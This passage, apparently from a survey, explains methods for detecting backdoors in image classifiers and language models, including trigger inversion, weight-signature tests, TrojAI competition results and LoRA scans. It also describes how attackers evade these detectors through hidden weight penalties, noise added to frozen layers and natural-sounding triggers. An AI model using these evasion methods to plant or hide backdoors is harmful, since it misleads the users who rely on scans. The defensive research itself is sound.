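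The paper's comparison of detection rates is less reliable. On CIFAR-10, with triggers that covered about 6% of the picture, it reports 98–100% for ABS on patches and other pixel triggers and 60–73% for Neural Cleanse. But the Neural Cleanse figure is how often it identified the target label, while the ABS figure is the average success rate of its reconstructed triggers. The trigger size also favored ABS, since Neural Cleanse missed every larger trigger in the paper's tests on this dataset. The difference was probably real, because Neural Cleanse fell to 7–27% with only one picture per label.

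Like pixel searches, ABS has trouble with natural trojans. For some clean CIFAR-10 models, it built a patch that resembled deer antlers and made the model label 80% of pictures "deer". Liu and colleagues also scanned 30 models from a public repository and found an age classifier in which a small patch changed the label of 88% of test pictures to "25–32". The next highest figure among the 15 age classifiers was 57%. They called the model suspicious, or at least faulty, but a scan alone can't determine which.

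The assumption about single neurons is easier to attack. Liu and colleagues trained models to spread the backdoor over several neurons, and ABS still detected them once it tried 40 candidates instead of 10. But *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) describes a backdoor that activates only when a picture contains both a yellow triangle and a red square. No single neuron activates it, and it easily evades ABS.

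### The target label's row in the last layer

*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) describes a trace of a backdoor that a user can check for without any pictures. A classifier's earlier layers turn a picture into a list of features $z$. The last layer has a row of weights $W_i$ for each label $i$, and the score for that label is the dot product $W_i \cdot z$. In most image classifiers, the features come out of a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so none of them is negative.

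Training changes each row a little with every example:

$$W_i \leftarrow W_i + \eta\,(y_i - \hat{y}_i)\, z$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\hat{y}_i$ is the probability that the network gives label $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if $i$ is the example's label and 0 otherwise. The bracket is positive only when $i$ is the example's label. Training therefore increases the "stop" row's weights on the features of stop signs and decreases its weights on the features of every other sign.

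Poisoned training data breaks this pattern for the target class's row. A picture of a stop sign with the trigger still has most of the features of a stop sign, but it is labeled as the target class, and the same is true of triggered pictures from every other class. Training therefore increases the target row's weights on features from the whole dataset. Because no feature is negative, the row's average rises above the averages of the other rows.

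To decide whether a row is unusual, Fields and colleagues use Dixon's Q test, a standard test for a single outlier in a small sample. They sort the average weights of the rows and compute

$$Q = \frac{w_{\text{largest}} - w_{\text{second largest}}}{w_{\text{largest}} - w_{\text{smallest}}}$$

Suppose the row averages for a classifier's eight labels are, in thousandths, −10, −8, −7, −6, −5, −4, −2 and 20. The gap between the two highest averages is 22 and the full range is 30, so $Q$ is 22/30, or about 0.73. This is above 0.468, the threshold for an outlier among eight values at 90% confidence, so the last label is the likely target.

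On 676 TrojAI models, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the backdoors with polygon triggers and flagged 3.8% of the clean models. Fields and colleagues chose the threshold using the scores of these same models, so it might do somewhat worse on others. For backdoors triggered by photo filters, the paper's text reports 2% missed at a false-alarm rate of 9%, but its table gives 16.3% missed at that rate. According to the table, missing only about 5% means a false-alarm rate of 44.6%.

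The test failed on one age classifier because the target's row had started out unusually low, and the backdoor didn't raise it enough to stand out. A weakly poisoned model is also harder to catch, since $Q$ tended to increase with the share of poisoned training data.

An attacker who knows about the test can add a penalty during training that keeps the target row's average near the others. When Fields and colleagues did this to traffic-sign networks, the signature disappeared. Clean accuracy fell from 97.6% to 95.8% and the attack success rate from 99.1% to 98.3%, losses many attackers would accept. But the penalty left an unusual cluster of slightly negative weights in the target's row, which a defender could look for.

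### Learning from labeled models

ABS and the Q test each start from a theory of what a backdoor does to a network. A defender with enough models known to be clean or backdoored can train a detector on them without such a theory. In MNTD, the method of *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019), the defender trains these models, known as shadow models. The defender leaves some clean and poisons the rest with triggers drawn at random from a wide range of settings, so that the detector does not depend on one kind of trigger.

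The defender then runs the same set of queries through every shadow model, joins each model's outputs into one vector, and trains a classifier on these vectors. The queries start out arbitrary, and training adjusts them together with the classifier to separate clean models from backdoored ones. To scan a new model, the defender needs only its outputs on the final queries. *Universal Litmus Patterns Revealing Backdoor Attacks in CNNs* (2020) reports that a similar method for image networks reached a ROC-AUC close to 1 on two small datasets and 0.94 on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder one.

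Scores like these made detection look nearly solved, at least for backdoors whose makers did not try to hide them. Mazeika and colleagues designed the Trojan Detection Challenge 2022 to test detection of deliberately hidden backdoors. The organizers added backdoors by fine-tuning clean networks, with penalties that kept each network similar to a clean one and made it ignore patterns that only resembled the trigger. The networks classified handwritten digits, traffic signs and the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

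In three tracks, participants had to detect backdoored networks, name the target label, and mark the trigger's position and shape. In a fourth, they planted backdoors and tried to evade the organizers' detectors. In a final round, they had to build detectors that could catch the backdoors made by one of the leading evasion methods.

| Task | Measure | Best entry | Neural Cleanse | MNTD | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
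| Detection | ROC-AUC | 0.9998 | 0.737 | 0.634 | 0.629 |
| Target label | accuracy | 98.6% | 55.7% | 28.6% | 41.6% |
| Trigger position and shape | overlap | 28.4% | 6.6% | 5.5% | – |
| Detection, final round | ROC-AUC | 1.00 | 0.603 | 0.498 | 0.490 |

In the evasion track, the organizers' best detector scored 0.94 on ordinary backdoors but only 0.49 on the winning entry. MNTD dropped to chance even though the organizers trained it on the submitted networks. Part of the entrants' apparent success came from a scoring flaw. The scoring rewarded them for pushing two simpler detectors below 0.5, although a defender could do better than chance by reversing such a detector's ranking. Even allowing for this, the winning methods evaded detection better than the organizers' own evasive backdoors.

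Surprisingly simple methods then detected the hidden backdoors. The Exness team, which won the detection track, trained simple regressors on summary statistics of each layer's weights and also used trigger inversion. A team from Indiana University Bloomington fed the network's weights directly into a classifier designed for time series and scored 1.00 in the final round.

These results show that a backdoor can evade every published detector and still leave an obvious trace in the weights. They are weaker evidence that scanning would work on a model from an unknown source, because participants could learn from labeled networks made by the same procedure as the test networks. If the clean networks did not go through the same further training as the backdoored ones, a classifier could also have learned to recognize that training instead of the backdoor.

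### Logistic regression on raw weights

Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, went further and dropped the summary statistics. They treated every weight in a network as a feature and fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a backdoor as

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c\,\cdot\, T + b)}}$$

where $T$ is the list of the network's weights, $c$ holds one coefficient per weight, and $b$ is a constant. Geometrically, the method looks for a flat surface in the space of all possible weights with clean models on one side and backdoored models on the other.

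A network has millions of weights and the defender has perhaps a hundred networks to learn from, so most of the work is in reducing the number of weights to consider. Huster and colleagues first subtract the pretrained model's weights if all the models began as copies of it. They then rescale each block of weights to a standard spread and keep the 25 blocks that best separate clean from backdoored training models. From those blocks, they keep the 1,000 weights that individually separate the models best. They used the same procedure in every TrojAI round, while most competitors adapted theirs to each one.

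The table compares its ROC-AUC with the one Reese and colleagues report for a method from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) that trains a classifier on statistics of each layer. The last column gives the best competing entry at the time Huster and colleagues wrote their paper.

| TrojAI round | Linear weights | ICSI statistics | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 0.96 | – | 0.96 |
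| 11, image classification | 0.99 | – | 0.96 |
| 13, object detection | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 14, game-playing agents | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 15, text question answering | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 16, game-playing agents | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

In round 13, the test models came from a different distribution than the training models and had different triggers, and the linear detector did little better than guessing. The only entry to score above 0.8 used a form of trigger inversion, which depends less on the training models. A weight classifier's high score therefore applies only when the suspect model resembles the labeled models used for training.

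A new trigger does not always make a detector fail. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small networks on pictures of clothing. Half of the backdoors used a checkerboard as the trigger, and the other half used a watermark. A detector trained on one trigger and tested on the other scored between 0.83 and 1.00, provided the researchers sorted the networks' weights first.

Sorting matters because the order of neurons inside a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. Suppose a backdoor always produces one unusually large weight. It might be the 17th weight in its block in one network and the 4,052nd in another, depending on the random starting weights. Logistic regression has one coefficient for each position, so it can't learn to detect a large weight whose position varies between networks. Sorting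 the weights in each block from smallest to largest always puts the largest in the last position.

Sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on the 2022 challenge's digit networks, which were trained from random initializations, and from 0.44 to 0.90 on the traffic-sign networks. But models fine-tuned from a common ancestor inherit its ordering, so a given position means roughly the same thing in all of them, and sorting discards this useful information. For one architecture in TrojAI's round 11, sorting lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.80, although the sorted and unsorted versions both scored 0.99 on the test server across the whole round.

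Another team, led by SRI, built classifiers whose output can't depend on the order of neurons, so the classifiers could use raw weights without sorting them. In a malware round, this method scored 0.80, compared with 0.67 for histograms of the weights. The method needed so much memory that ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights did not fit on a 24-gigabyte graphics card, and language models have many more layers, which are also far larger.

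It remains unclear what these classifiers detect. Huster and colleagues tested whether backdoored models have larger weights, since such models have to react strongly to a small trigger. On round 11, the average size of the weights separated clean from backdoored models no better than chance, but a classifier that received the size of the weights in each block separately was right 64% of the time. The weights therefore carry some information about backdoors, but without a good explanation of why, it is hard to predict when that information will disappear.

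### The final-layer signature in code models

The round 15 results on question answering show that weight analysis can work on text, but the models were fairly small and the defenders had labeled examples. In *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024) tested whether the simpler signature in the last layer also appears in language models of code. They used nine pretrained models, including CodeBERT and several versions of CodeT5, fine-tuned for two tasks, detecting vulnerable code and deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing.

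The triggers were renamed variables or lines of code that have no effect, such as a check that always passes. Most of the backdoors worked well. Renamed variables, for example, changed the prediction from "vulnerable" to "safe" 93–99% of the time. But when Hussain and colleagues plotted the weights in the last layer, the target label's row had not shifted relative to the other label's row in any of the models.

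They then froze all the pretrained weights and trained only the last layer, which should have forced the backdoor into the layer they were examining. Four such models had attack success rates above 60%, and their rows showed no major shift either. *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024) describes another study by the same group, which compared clean and poisoned versions of CodeBERT and found no significant differences in attention weights and biases.

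Hussain and colleagues suggest that large models spread the backdoor over more weights, and that their triggers require smaller changes because they are subtler than photo filters. The frozen models count against the first explanation because only their last layer can change, so the backdoor can't spread beyond it, however large the rest of the model is.

The experiment shows that the signature is useless on these models, but it can't show that size is the cause, because the reasoning behind the signature suggests other explanations. That reasoning requires features that are never negative, but language models usually pass both positive and negative features to their last layer, so adding them to a row need not raise its average. These classifiers also had just two labels, so each training step moves the two rows by equal and opposite amounts and leaves no unaffected rows for comparison.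 With only two values, Dixon's $Q$ is always 1. Finally, the attackers poisoned only 2–5% of the training data, compared with as much as 50% for some TrojAI models.

### Does the signal fade as models grow?

Reese and colleagues argue that backdoors are harder to detect in larger networks. In a small network, a backdoor needs fairly large changes to individual weights. In a large one, many tiny changes can add up to a strong effect, especially if the network has far more capacity than its task requires. When the ICSI team kept the dataset and the type of trigger fixed, detection accuracy fell as the image classifiers got larger.

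Reese and colleagues give two caveats about the ICSI result. A larger model yields more features, so the detector needs more training models to avoid overfitting, and the architectures differed in kind as well as size. A drop in accuracy could therefore mean that the trace is fainter or that the detector has too few examples to learn it.

TrojAI's ninth round allows a partial test, because Huster and colleagues could vary the number of training examples without changing the models themselves. The round combined three text tasks with three architectures, which left about 23 training models for each of the nine detectors, and many performed poorly. After they added the published test models, which roughly quadrupled the training set, every detector scored at least 0.6 and the average was 0.77, so a shortage of labeled models had clearly caused some of the poor performance. Even with the larger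 set, detection on question answering was worse for RoBERTa than for the simpler DistilBERT and Electra, as one would expect from the capacity argument.

The shortage of labeled models is much worse for text generators. The linear method generally needs about 50, and TrojAI's language-model rounds provided 11 or 12. Failure under those conditions would be weak evidence that a large model's weights contain no trace of a backdoor. Of the competing explanations, the shortage has the most direct evidence.

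Another possibility is that fine-tuning changes a large model too little for the difference to stand out. A user who has the original model can reduce this problem by subtracting its weights, which in round 15 raised the linear detector's ROC-AUC from 0.90 to 0.97. Small changes therefore hide a backdoor mainly when the original model is unavailable, as when the attacker trained the model from scratch.

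Text generators also lack the single target label that ABS and the last-layer signature depend on. ABS relies on a jump in one score, but a text generator produces a new set of scores for every token. The generator's last layer has a row for each token in the vocabulary, but a target such as "insert an advertisement" involves many tokens, none of which has to become more likely in general. Both methods would therefore fail regardless of model size. A classifier trained on model weights does not have this problem because it can be used without knowing the target.

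### Reading what fine-tuning changed

Recent work on language models has mostly studied the difference between a fine-tuned model and its original. The easiest case is LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and stores a compact update for some of the weight matrices. People share these updates, called adapters, as separate files, so a scanner can inspect the change without having to extract it.

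*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina et al., 2026) computes five statistics from a LoRA adapter's update to each of four attention matrices, describing how the update's strength is spread across directions. A logistic regression on the resulting 20 numbers separated poisoned from benign adapters with 100% accuracy on three families of models with 2 to 3 billion parameters.

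That is strong evidence that a model's size alone does not make a backdoor invisible. It doesn't fully answer the capacity argument, because an adapter is small and gives an attacker little room to hide anything. The detector also learned from labeled adapters, and round 13 suggests that it may do worse when an attacker uses a method missing from the training set.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that needs no labeled models. It computes a statistic from a fine-tuned model's weights, without running the model, and uses it to rank every token in the vocabulary. In a successful scan, the top-ranked token belongs to the trigger phrase. This is a considerable improvement over most weight analysis, which gives only a probability that something is wrong, because the user can test the token.

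Khilar also tried to defeat the method. It still succeeded on 12 of 14 models when the attacker froze the early layers it scans, and on 10 of 12 when the attacker retrained those layers on clean data. But it failed on all 16 models when the attacker froze layers beyond the scanned range and then made other changes to the frozen layers. Adding random noise of the right size was enough, and the backdoor still worked every time in the eight models given noise. In eight of the 16 models, the trigger still ranked first at some location, but a stronger false signal elsewhere outranked it in the final result.

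False alarms may be a bigger obstacle in practice, because ordinary fine-tuning changes weights too. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found weight anomalies even in its control, a harmlessly adapted model. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) tests whether a language model can review a one-page summary of a weight change. It says that the clean models in earlier studies all do ordinary tasks, and that none has a harmless rule that changes the output as narrowly as a backdoor does. For example, a company might train a model to add a legal notice whenever a customer mentions a certain product. The benign adapters in the LoRA study came from general tasks such as reasoning, coding and question answering, so its perfect score doesn't show how often its detector would wrongly flag such a model.

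## Searching for a trigger made of words

A text classifier, like an image classifier, chooses among a few labels. A sentiment classifier, for example, decides whether a review is positive or negative. A scanner can therefore try each label as the possible target and check, as Neural Cleanse does, whether one small addition makes the classifier assign that label to every input. But Neural Cleanse finds the addition by adjusting pixel colors in small steps, which isn't possible with words.

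### A point between two words

BERT, a text model that Google released in 2018, splits a sentence into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a list of 30,522. It then uses a table to convert each token number into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents the token's meaning. Every step after the lookup is differentiable, so a scanner can use the gradient to estimate how a small change to an embedding would alter the output. The scanner can't compute a gradient for the token numbers themselves, because they are whole numbers and can't change by a small amount.

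One way around this is to optimize the embedding itself and then take the nearest real word. *PICCOLO*, by Liu, Shen and colleagues, tried this on a TrojAI sentiment classifier whose trigger was "immensity". The search found an embedding that flipped all 20 test sentences, but the nearest word, "lankan", flipped only a quarter of them. Real tokens occupy a tiny part of the embedding space, and the model wasn't trained on the points between them, so its behavior there is more or less arbitrary. Some of those points force the target label in clean models too, so the search also raises false alarms.

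Trying every combination of real tokens takes far too long. Some language models have a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so the number of possible three-token triggers is

$$150{,}000^3 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{15}$$

A scanner running a thousand tests a second would need about 107,000 years to try every three-token trigger from a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, and each token added to the trigger would multiply that time by 150,000. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) restricted the search to about 58,000 English tokens, since other scripts would stand out in an English text, but trying every three-token trigger would still take about 6,200 years.

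### PICCOLO: a probability for every word

PICCOLO, a scanner from the Purdue-led team, keeps the gradient but applies it to probabilities. It represents an unknown word as a list $x$ of 7,000 numbers, one for each word in a dictionary of common English words, and computes the embedding from that list:

$$x = \frac{\tanh(z)+1}{2}, \qquad e = x \cdot M_{\text{word}\to\text{token}} \cdot M_{\text{token}\to\text{embedding}}$$

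The first matrix spells each word out in tokens, and the second is the model's own lookup table. For a known word, $x$ is 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else, so the formula returns the word's ordinary embeddings. During the search $x$ contains fractions, and $e$ is a weighted mixture of many words. The scanner can then adjust $z$ gradually to raise the weight of one word and lower another. For each label $y_t$, the main part of what it minimizes is

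$$\min_{z}\ \ell\big(y_t, f(s \oplus x)\big) \quad \text{for } s \in X$$

where $X$ is a set of clean sentences and $s \oplus x$ is a sentence with the unknown word inserted. This is the first term of the Neural Cleanse formula, with a word in place of a patch.

The spelling matrix matters because BERT splits "immensity" into "im", "men" and "sity". An older method searched for three tokens without requiring them to form a word. It found "im", "van" and "duty", which together flipped only 70% of the sentences. PICCOLO raises or lowers the weights of a word's tokens together, and it found "immensity".

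The second term of the Neural Cleanse formula, which shrinks the patch, has no good equivalent in text, because a word can't be removed gradually and a long enough string of words will flip even a clean model's predictions. PICCOLO therefore searches for two words instead of trying to reconstruct a whole trigger. It takes the highest-ranked candidates and tests them alone and in pairs. If any of these flips more than 90% of the sentences, it reports a backdoor.

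Some triggers are too long for this. One TrojAI model responded to "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief", and no single word or pair from that phrase had a high success rate. For such cases PICCOLO has a second test, which measures how sharply the model reacts to each candidate word. It inserts the word into half of a large set of sentences and trains a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to tell which sentences contain it. The probe's weights $\theta$ show where the model records the presence of the word. PICCOLO then varies each activation in turn across its usual range and measures how far the target label's score moves relative to the other label's, which gives an importance $I_i$ for each activation. The result for word $w$ is

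$$d_w = \sum_i \theta_i I_i$$

Clean models also record which words a sentence contains. In an ordinary pretrained BERT, probes detected 500 randomly chosen words with more than 90% accuracy on average. A backdoored model differs in that its choice of label depends on these activations. For "belief", $d_w$ was 193, while the highest value for the most likely candidate in a clean model was 119. Liu and colleagues set the threshold at 170 by experiment. PICCOLO's accuracy on the test models of TrojAI's sixth round fell from 90.7% to 76.9% without this second test, and to 81.9% when the scanner searched over tokens instead of words.

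### DBS: lowering the temperature in stages

PICCOLO can miss a trigger that is not in its 7,000-word dictionary. When Liu and colleagues planted such triggers, it detected only 53–58% of the backdoored models. A larger dictionary that included the trigger words raised this to 83–87%, but their graphics card ran out of memory beyond 21,000 words.

The same team's other scanner searches over all of BERT's tokens. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, call it DBS. For each position in the trigger, it gives every token $j$ a score $w_j$ and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax:

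$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(w_j/T)}{\sum_k \exp(w_k/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the probabilities favor the highest-scoring token. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 2, their probabilities are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, a blend that corresponds to no real token. At 0.2, the first token has a probability of 0.99. A low temperature therefore forces the search to settle on real tokens, but a search that starts at a low temperature tends to get stuck on a real token that doesn't work.

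DBS starts at a high temperature and checks the loss at regular intervals. The loss is small when the candidate trigger reliably forces the target. If the loss is small, DBS halves the temperature. If not, it multiplies the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise to the scores so that the search restarts from a different point. This works because the planted trigger has a small loss at every temperature, while a blend that exploits the model's arbitrary behavior between tokens stops working as the temperature drops.

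Shen and colleagues tested both steps on 40 models for each of three tasks. The full method classified 93–98% of the models correctly. When they kept the temperature fixed, accuracy fell to 60–63%, mostly because of false alarms on clean models. When they lowered it and never raised it again, accuracy was 85–90%, and the scanner missed more backdoors.

DBS reports a backdoor if the final loss is below a threshold, which Shen and colleagues set using a quarter of TrojAI's labeled training models. The right threshold depends on the attack, so a user who doesn't know the attack can't tell which threshold to use. With a threshold of 0.3, Shen and colleagues detected backdoors triggered by a sentence structure or by synonyms with 95–100% accuracy. For SOS, an attack that trains the model to ignore incomplete triggers, they reached 87.5% accuracy with a threshold of 1.

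An attacker can also keep the loss from getting suspiciously small by training the backdoor less thoroughly. In Shen and colleagues' tests, this lowered detection accuracy to 55–65%, close to guessing, but the trigger then worked only about half the time.

### Scores in the TrojAI text rounds

These are PICCOLO's ROC-AUC scores in the first three text rounds:

| TrojAI round | Task | Test models | Holdout models | Best other entry, test models |
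|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | sentiment | 0.936 | 0.956 | 0.958 |
| 6 | sentiment | 0.943 | 0.918 | 0.919 |
| 7 | labeling names of people and places | 0.920 | 0.917 | 0.908 |

The Purdue team's scores of 0.92 to 0.94 on the test models are slightly better than its 0.90 to 0.92 on images, so words need not be harder to search than pixels. The round 5 score is less convincing than the others because the training and test models in that round shared many triggers, and the team added a classifier trained on the labeled models to exploit this. DBS classified 95.4% of the test models correctly in round 6, 91.6% in round 7 and 90.5% in round 8, which covered question answering. It took three to ten minutes per model.

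The team kept the objective used for images, which was to find one addition that sends all clean inputs to the same label. It had to rebuild the search, and it needed a new measure of suspicion because text has no patch size to compare across labels. Reese and colleagues observed the same pattern throughout TrojAI. When a team moved to a new kind of model, the overall technique often stayed the same, but making it work took a lot of effort.

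Scanners that worked on one kind of text model did not always work on another, either. T-Miner, an earlier scanner, trains a text generator to write candidate triggers. When Liu and colleagues tested it, it correctly classified 88% of small recurrent networks, the kind used in the original T-Miner work, but 51–53% of transformers from the round 6 test set.

### Words that simply mean "positive"

Text also has natural trojans, words that act like triggers although no one planted them. Adding "magnificent" to a bad review, for example, may well make a clean classifier call the review positive. A scanner that looks for words with a strong effect on the label will find many of these.

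PICCOLO and DBS can both filter them out using a clean model for the same task. PICCOLO optionally penalizes candidates that also fool the clean model, and DBS used one in its sentiment scans to keep the candidates neutral. Li and colleagues point out that this approach has a weakness, because someone who has a clean model for the task could simply use that model instead. Their own scanners need only the suspect model and a few clean examples of each class.

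The first of these, which Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, describe, gives up on gradients and builds the trigger one token at a time. It treats a language model as a classifier by considering only a fixed set of answers, such as "positive" and "negative". For a candidate trigger $z$ and target $t$, it computes

$$L_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda K_t(z)$$

The first term, $M_t$, is the probability of the correct answer minus the probability of the target, averaged over clean examples from the other classes. It approaches −1 when the trigger makes the model confidently predict the target. The second term, $K_t$, is large when the model's activations for the candidate alone are similar to its activations for ordinary examples of the target class, so it penalizes words like "magnificent" that are already associated with that class.

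The scanner ranks every token by $L_t$ and keeps the best 20. It then tries every token before and after each of these, keeps the best 20 pairs, and extends them to triples by trying every token in each possible position. With 58,000 tokens, it tests about 5.9 million candidates per class instead of all 195 trillion possible triples.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of Flan-T5-small, a small Google language model, on movie reviews, and planted the trigger "Tell me seriously" in five of them. "Seriously" was among the five highest-ranked single tokens in all five backdoored models. They also list the highest-ranked triples for two of the models, and the full phrase came first in one and second in the other. A plot of the scores showed a clear separation between the five backdoors and the clean cases. But the experiment covered only ten small models and one trigger, and a blacklist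 of about 6,100 positive and negative tokens helped the scanner.

### A penalty inside the search

The 2026 scanner, CSO-LLM, replaces $K_t$ with a more precise penalty. The example that motivated it is another backdoored Flan-T5-small with the same trigger. When Li and colleagues ranked single tokens by $M_t$ alone, the top of the list was full of words such as "Effective", "adept" and "empowered", and "seriously" came 830th. A search that keeps 20 candidates would have dropped it at once. The new penalty is

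$$C_t(z) = \text{average of } \cos\big(\phi(x+z)-\phi(x),\ \phi(x')-\phi(x)\big)$$

where $\phi$ gives the activations at one layer, $x$ is an example from another class, and $x'$ is an example from the target class. The first difference is the change that the trigger causes. The second is the change that would turn a typical negative review into a typical positive one. "Magnificent" moves a review in roughly that direction, so its cosine is positive. "Tell me seriously" changes the answer by a different route, and its cosine was usually slightly negative. Ex-Ray applied a similar idea to images, but only after another scanner had finished its search. In CSO-LLM the penalty guides the search from the first token. With it, "seriously" rose from 830th place to second, and "Effective" fell from first to 2,354th.

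The user must still choose a layer and a weight for the penalty. To do this without reference models, the user copies the suspect model, fine-tunes some copies on clean data, plants a known backdoor in others, and picks the settings with which the scanner best distinguishes the two groups.

Li and colleagues tested two triggers, the three-token phrase "Tell me seriously" and the single rare token "mb", on four models with up to 4 billion parameters. The table gives their results for the largest, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, which they fine-tuned to sort questions into seven topics. Each trigger has 20 backdoored models, and a detection counts only if the scanner also identifies the right target.

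| Method | Phrase detected (of 20) | "mb" detected (of 20) | False alarms (of 10 clean models) | Phrase tokens recovered (of 60) | "mb" recovered (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, real tokens | 19 | 19 | 1 | 55 | 20 |
| CSO-LLM, embeddings | 16 | 19 | 2 | – | – |
| Same token search, no penalty | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 | 20 |
| DBS | 7 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| PICCOLO | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | – |

The second row is a faster version that optimizes embeddings and detects backdoors without reconstructing the trigger. In the third row, which omits the penalty, the search found "mb" every time, but it never picked the right target class and it flagged every clean model. It also recovered less than a quarter of the three-token phrase, so one token is much easier to find than three.

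The older scanners probably look worse here than they should, because Li and colleagues reimplemented them for these models and changed some of their settings, and PICCOLO's dictionary didn't contain "mb". On a two-class sentiment task with the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, PICCOLO detected 37 of 40 strongly backdoored models with no false alarms, while CSO-LLM detected 39 with one false alarm. Even there, PICCOLO recovered only 6 of the 60 tokens in the phrase, so a scanner can detect a backdoor reliably without identifying the trigger.

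CSO-LLM is accurate but slow. On Qwen3-0.6B, the token search took 1,400 minutes (about 23 hours) per model, compared with 8 minutes for DBS and 20 for the embedding version.

Attackers can also exploit the penalty. When Li and colleagues used the trigger "magnificent", the token search still detected all ten models, but with "fabulous magnificent" both versions missed all ten. They argue that such an attack is no longer stealthy, because other positive words, such as "excellent", then flipped the answer 42% of the time at the median, compared with 13% for the neutral trigger, and because a filter that removes out-of-place words from inputs caught both trigger words. But a user who relied on the scan alone, without the filter, would have accepted all ten models.

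Another weakness of building a trigger token by token is that part of the trigger must already have some effect, as "Seriously" alone did. An attack like SOS, which trains the model to ignore incomplete triggers, would probably remove the signal the search follows.

### Triggers that read naturally

An attacker may choose a trigger that fits into ordinary prose, but a search that scores words only by their effect on the label may return nonsense instead. In one backdoored TrojAI sentiment model, the planted trigger was "tale", but the word with the strongest effect was "marven". "Marven" is an unintended trigger, like the airplane wing that Neural Cleanse found instead of a yellow rectangle.

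Xie, He and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic and Precise Trigger Inversion*, add a penalty for text that reads badly. Their scanner, SemInv, uses a second language model to measure how surprising a text is:

$$\ell_{\text{sem}}(x) = -\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

It then searches for a trigger $t$ that minimizes

$$\ell_{\text{target}} + \lambda\Big(\big|\ell_{\text{sem}}(x) - \ell_{\text{sem}}(x \oplus t)\big| + \ell_{\text{sem}}(t)\Big)$$

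The first term is small when the trigger forces the target label. The terms in brackets are small when the trigger reads well and inserting it barely changes how natural the sentence sounds. With this penalty, the search result changed from "marven" to "tale".

SemInv also has a new test for false alarms. A planted trigger often works only under certain conditions, such as at the start of a text or on one class of input. SemInv therefore moves the candidate trigger within the text, tries it on different labels, and shortens it. It treats an unusually large change in the success rate as a sign of a backdoor.

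Xie and colleagues report that SemInv reached 94.2% accuracy on the round 6 test models, almost two points above the better of PICCOLO and DBS in their own runs. But Shen and colleagues had reported 95.4% for DBS on that round's test models, so the ranking may depend on who ran the comparison. Xie and colleagues also acknowledge that SemInv's reconstructions are still often inaccurate.

Other triggers are sentence structures or writing styles. One attack rewrites each sentence to open with a clause such as "when you see", and another rewrites it in the style of the Bible. PICCOLO searches only for words, but it detected the first kind with at least 90% accuracy. It could do this because the rewriting made phrases like "when you" far more common in the poisoned examples, and the model learned to associate them with the target.

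A language model can also propose the trigger. In *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.3 looks for odd patterns in the training data, rewrites clean texts to match them, and revises its guess according to how strongly the backdoored classifier responds. Retraining BERT classifiers on the rewritten texts with correct labels cut the average attack success rate from 93% to 14%. The method handled fixed words and also triggers based on style or sentence structure. But it needs the poisoned training data, which someone who downloads a finished model doesn't have.

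A trigger may also be a fact that the text conveys, such as that the year is 2028, which an attacker could express in many ways. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers from language models when they already knew the backdoored behavior. They first searched for a change to the model's activations that produced the behavior, then looked for known concepts that resembled the change. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A user scanning a model that writes free text usually doesn't know the behavior and has no short list of labels to try. BAIT, a later scanner from Purdue, therefore searches for the target instead of the trigger.

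## Scanning a model that writes free text

Every trigger search so far has relied on a known target or a short list of possible ones. No such list exists for a model that writes free text, because its target can be any sequence of tokens. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a chatbot that answers a question about an election with "Micheal! He is the best" if the question contains the trigger. That target is seven tokens long and Meta's Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000, so the number of possible targets of that length is

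$$32{,}000^7 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{31}$$

A scanner that worked like Neural Cleanse would have to run a separate trigger search for each of them.

### Searching for trigger and target together

A scanner can search for the trigger and the target text at the same time. Shen and colleagues adapted five existing search methods, including DBS, to do this one target token at a time. The search first adjusts a candidate trigger until many different prompts lead to the same next-token probabilities, since a planted trigger should produce the same output regardless of the rest of the prompt. It then takes the most likely token as the start of the target, appends it to every prompt, and adjusts the trigger again so that the prompts lead to the same second token, while trying to preserve the first.

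The same trigger has to produce every token of the target, and a change that makes the latest token more likely can make earlier ones less likely. Shen and colleagues planted the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" in a Llama 2 model, with the target "animal cruelty is a normal and acceptable practice", and ran four of the methods for 1,000 steps each. The loss swung up and down and ended near 4.5 for all four. The real trigger and target would have given 0.1.

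### Predicting a target from its first token

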